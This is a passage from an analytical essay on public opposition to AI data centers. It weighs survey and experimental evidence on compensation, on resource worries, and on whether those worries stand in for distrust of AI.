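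Opponents also point out that technology companies are rich. Their wealth lets them afford a charge and gives them power in negotiations with regulators, but it doesn't affect how much damage they do. A struggling AI company that burns as much gas as a profitable one causes the same harm and should pay the same charge.

Wealth matters more for compensation. In June, the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a University of Virginia survey of 3,200 adults, asked people who didn't support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, but 22 percent would accept only payments above $1 million. The institute calculates that paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million. A developer could afford that, since a one-gigawatt data center costs about $8.5 billion a year. The answers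 are a poor measure of harm, though, because the offer was hypothetical and people had good reason to name a high price.

### Whether energy and water stand in for other objections

Most opponents of data centers, when asked to give their own reasons, cite the data centers rather than AI. In an April 2026 Gallup survey, half of opponents mentioned resource use, including 18 percent who named water and 18 percent who named energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, such as traffic, and 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. Masley calculates from Gallup's categories that between 14 and 27 percent mentioned AI itself. Gallup's summary has no separate category for climate change, although climate damage is by far the largest external cost of data centers.

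*The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found a similar pattern, with 43 percent of the posts against data centers centered on resources. But Reddit users aren't typical of the public, and people may give a reason that sounds respectable instead of their real one. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* argues that critics choose water because nobody will defend wasting it and complaining about it makes them feel morally superior. The essay gives no survey evidence for this.

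Molly Taft's more plausible version, in the article that Undark republished, is that people who eat hamburgers without thinking about water may object to AI's water use because they don't believe AI is worth it. That position is consistent, since whether a use of water is wasteful depends on the value of what it produces. But it is a judgment about AI's value, so reducing AI's water use might not change it.

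A randomized experiment by the National Security Institute offers some support for this view. *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) compared attitudes to data centers with attitudes to warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. It concludes that people weigh the pros and cons of the other facilities but respond to a data center proposal as if they were being asked to judge the AI industry. The published summary gives no figures, so the strength of the effect is unclear.

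An earlier Harvard survey suggests otherwise. It asked 1,000 people in November 2025 about data centers, factories, warehouses and petrochemical plants. Its designer, Stephen Ansolabehere, concluded that people judge data centers much as they judge other big projects. *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports that expected quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor. The link between expected power prices and support fell by about half after Ansolabehere accounted for the other factors. These are correlations, and people who already dislike data centers will probably say that one would make life worse. Opinion has also changed a lot since the survey.

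If people worry about water and power use because they lack context, comparisons should reduce that worry. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, tested this on about 2,200 voters. Everyone read that a data center had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in a month. A third also read that seven golf courses use that much water, and another third that 100,000 homes use that much electricity. The comparisons made little difference, and opposition stayed above 60 percent. However, each group had only about 750 people, so the survey could have missed a change of a few points. The comparison to 100,000 homes also may not have sounded reassuring.

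Two advocacy groups found larger changes when they attached conditions to data centers. AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports that opposition fell from 57 to 38 percent when a data center came with AI safety rules. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* reports that voters supported data centers that run on clean energy by a margin of 25 points. Each group found that people wanted the policy it promotes. Almost any attractive promise may raise support for a project, so neither result shows what people's main objection is.

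Timing is Masley's best evidence against the idea that opposition to data centers is a stand-in for distrust of AI or dislike of the companies behind it. Opposition to nearby data centers rose by 33 points in a year, while the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has barely changed since about the release of ChatGPT. Dislike of the companies doesn't explain the increase well either. Only 5 percent of Americans strongly disapprove of Google and 8 percent of Amazon, and Amazon's warehouses are popular. But distrust of AI could still contribute if people who already felt it have only recently connected it with data centers. AI data centers poll worse than traditional ones, though they are also often much larger, which could explain some of the difference.

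The evidence suggests that most opponents are sincerely concerned about resources, and that distrust of AI strengthens the opposition of a substantial minority. Motives also vary from place to place. Spotlight PA (2026) describes local disputes in which people are motivated by light pollution, greenhouse gases or fears that AI threatens human survival.

A better experiment would describe the same data center to everyone but randomly vary its water use, its effect on bills, its noise, and whether it runs AI or another service, such as hospital records. If opposition depended mostly on whether the data center ran AI, lower bills and dry cooling would win over few opponents.
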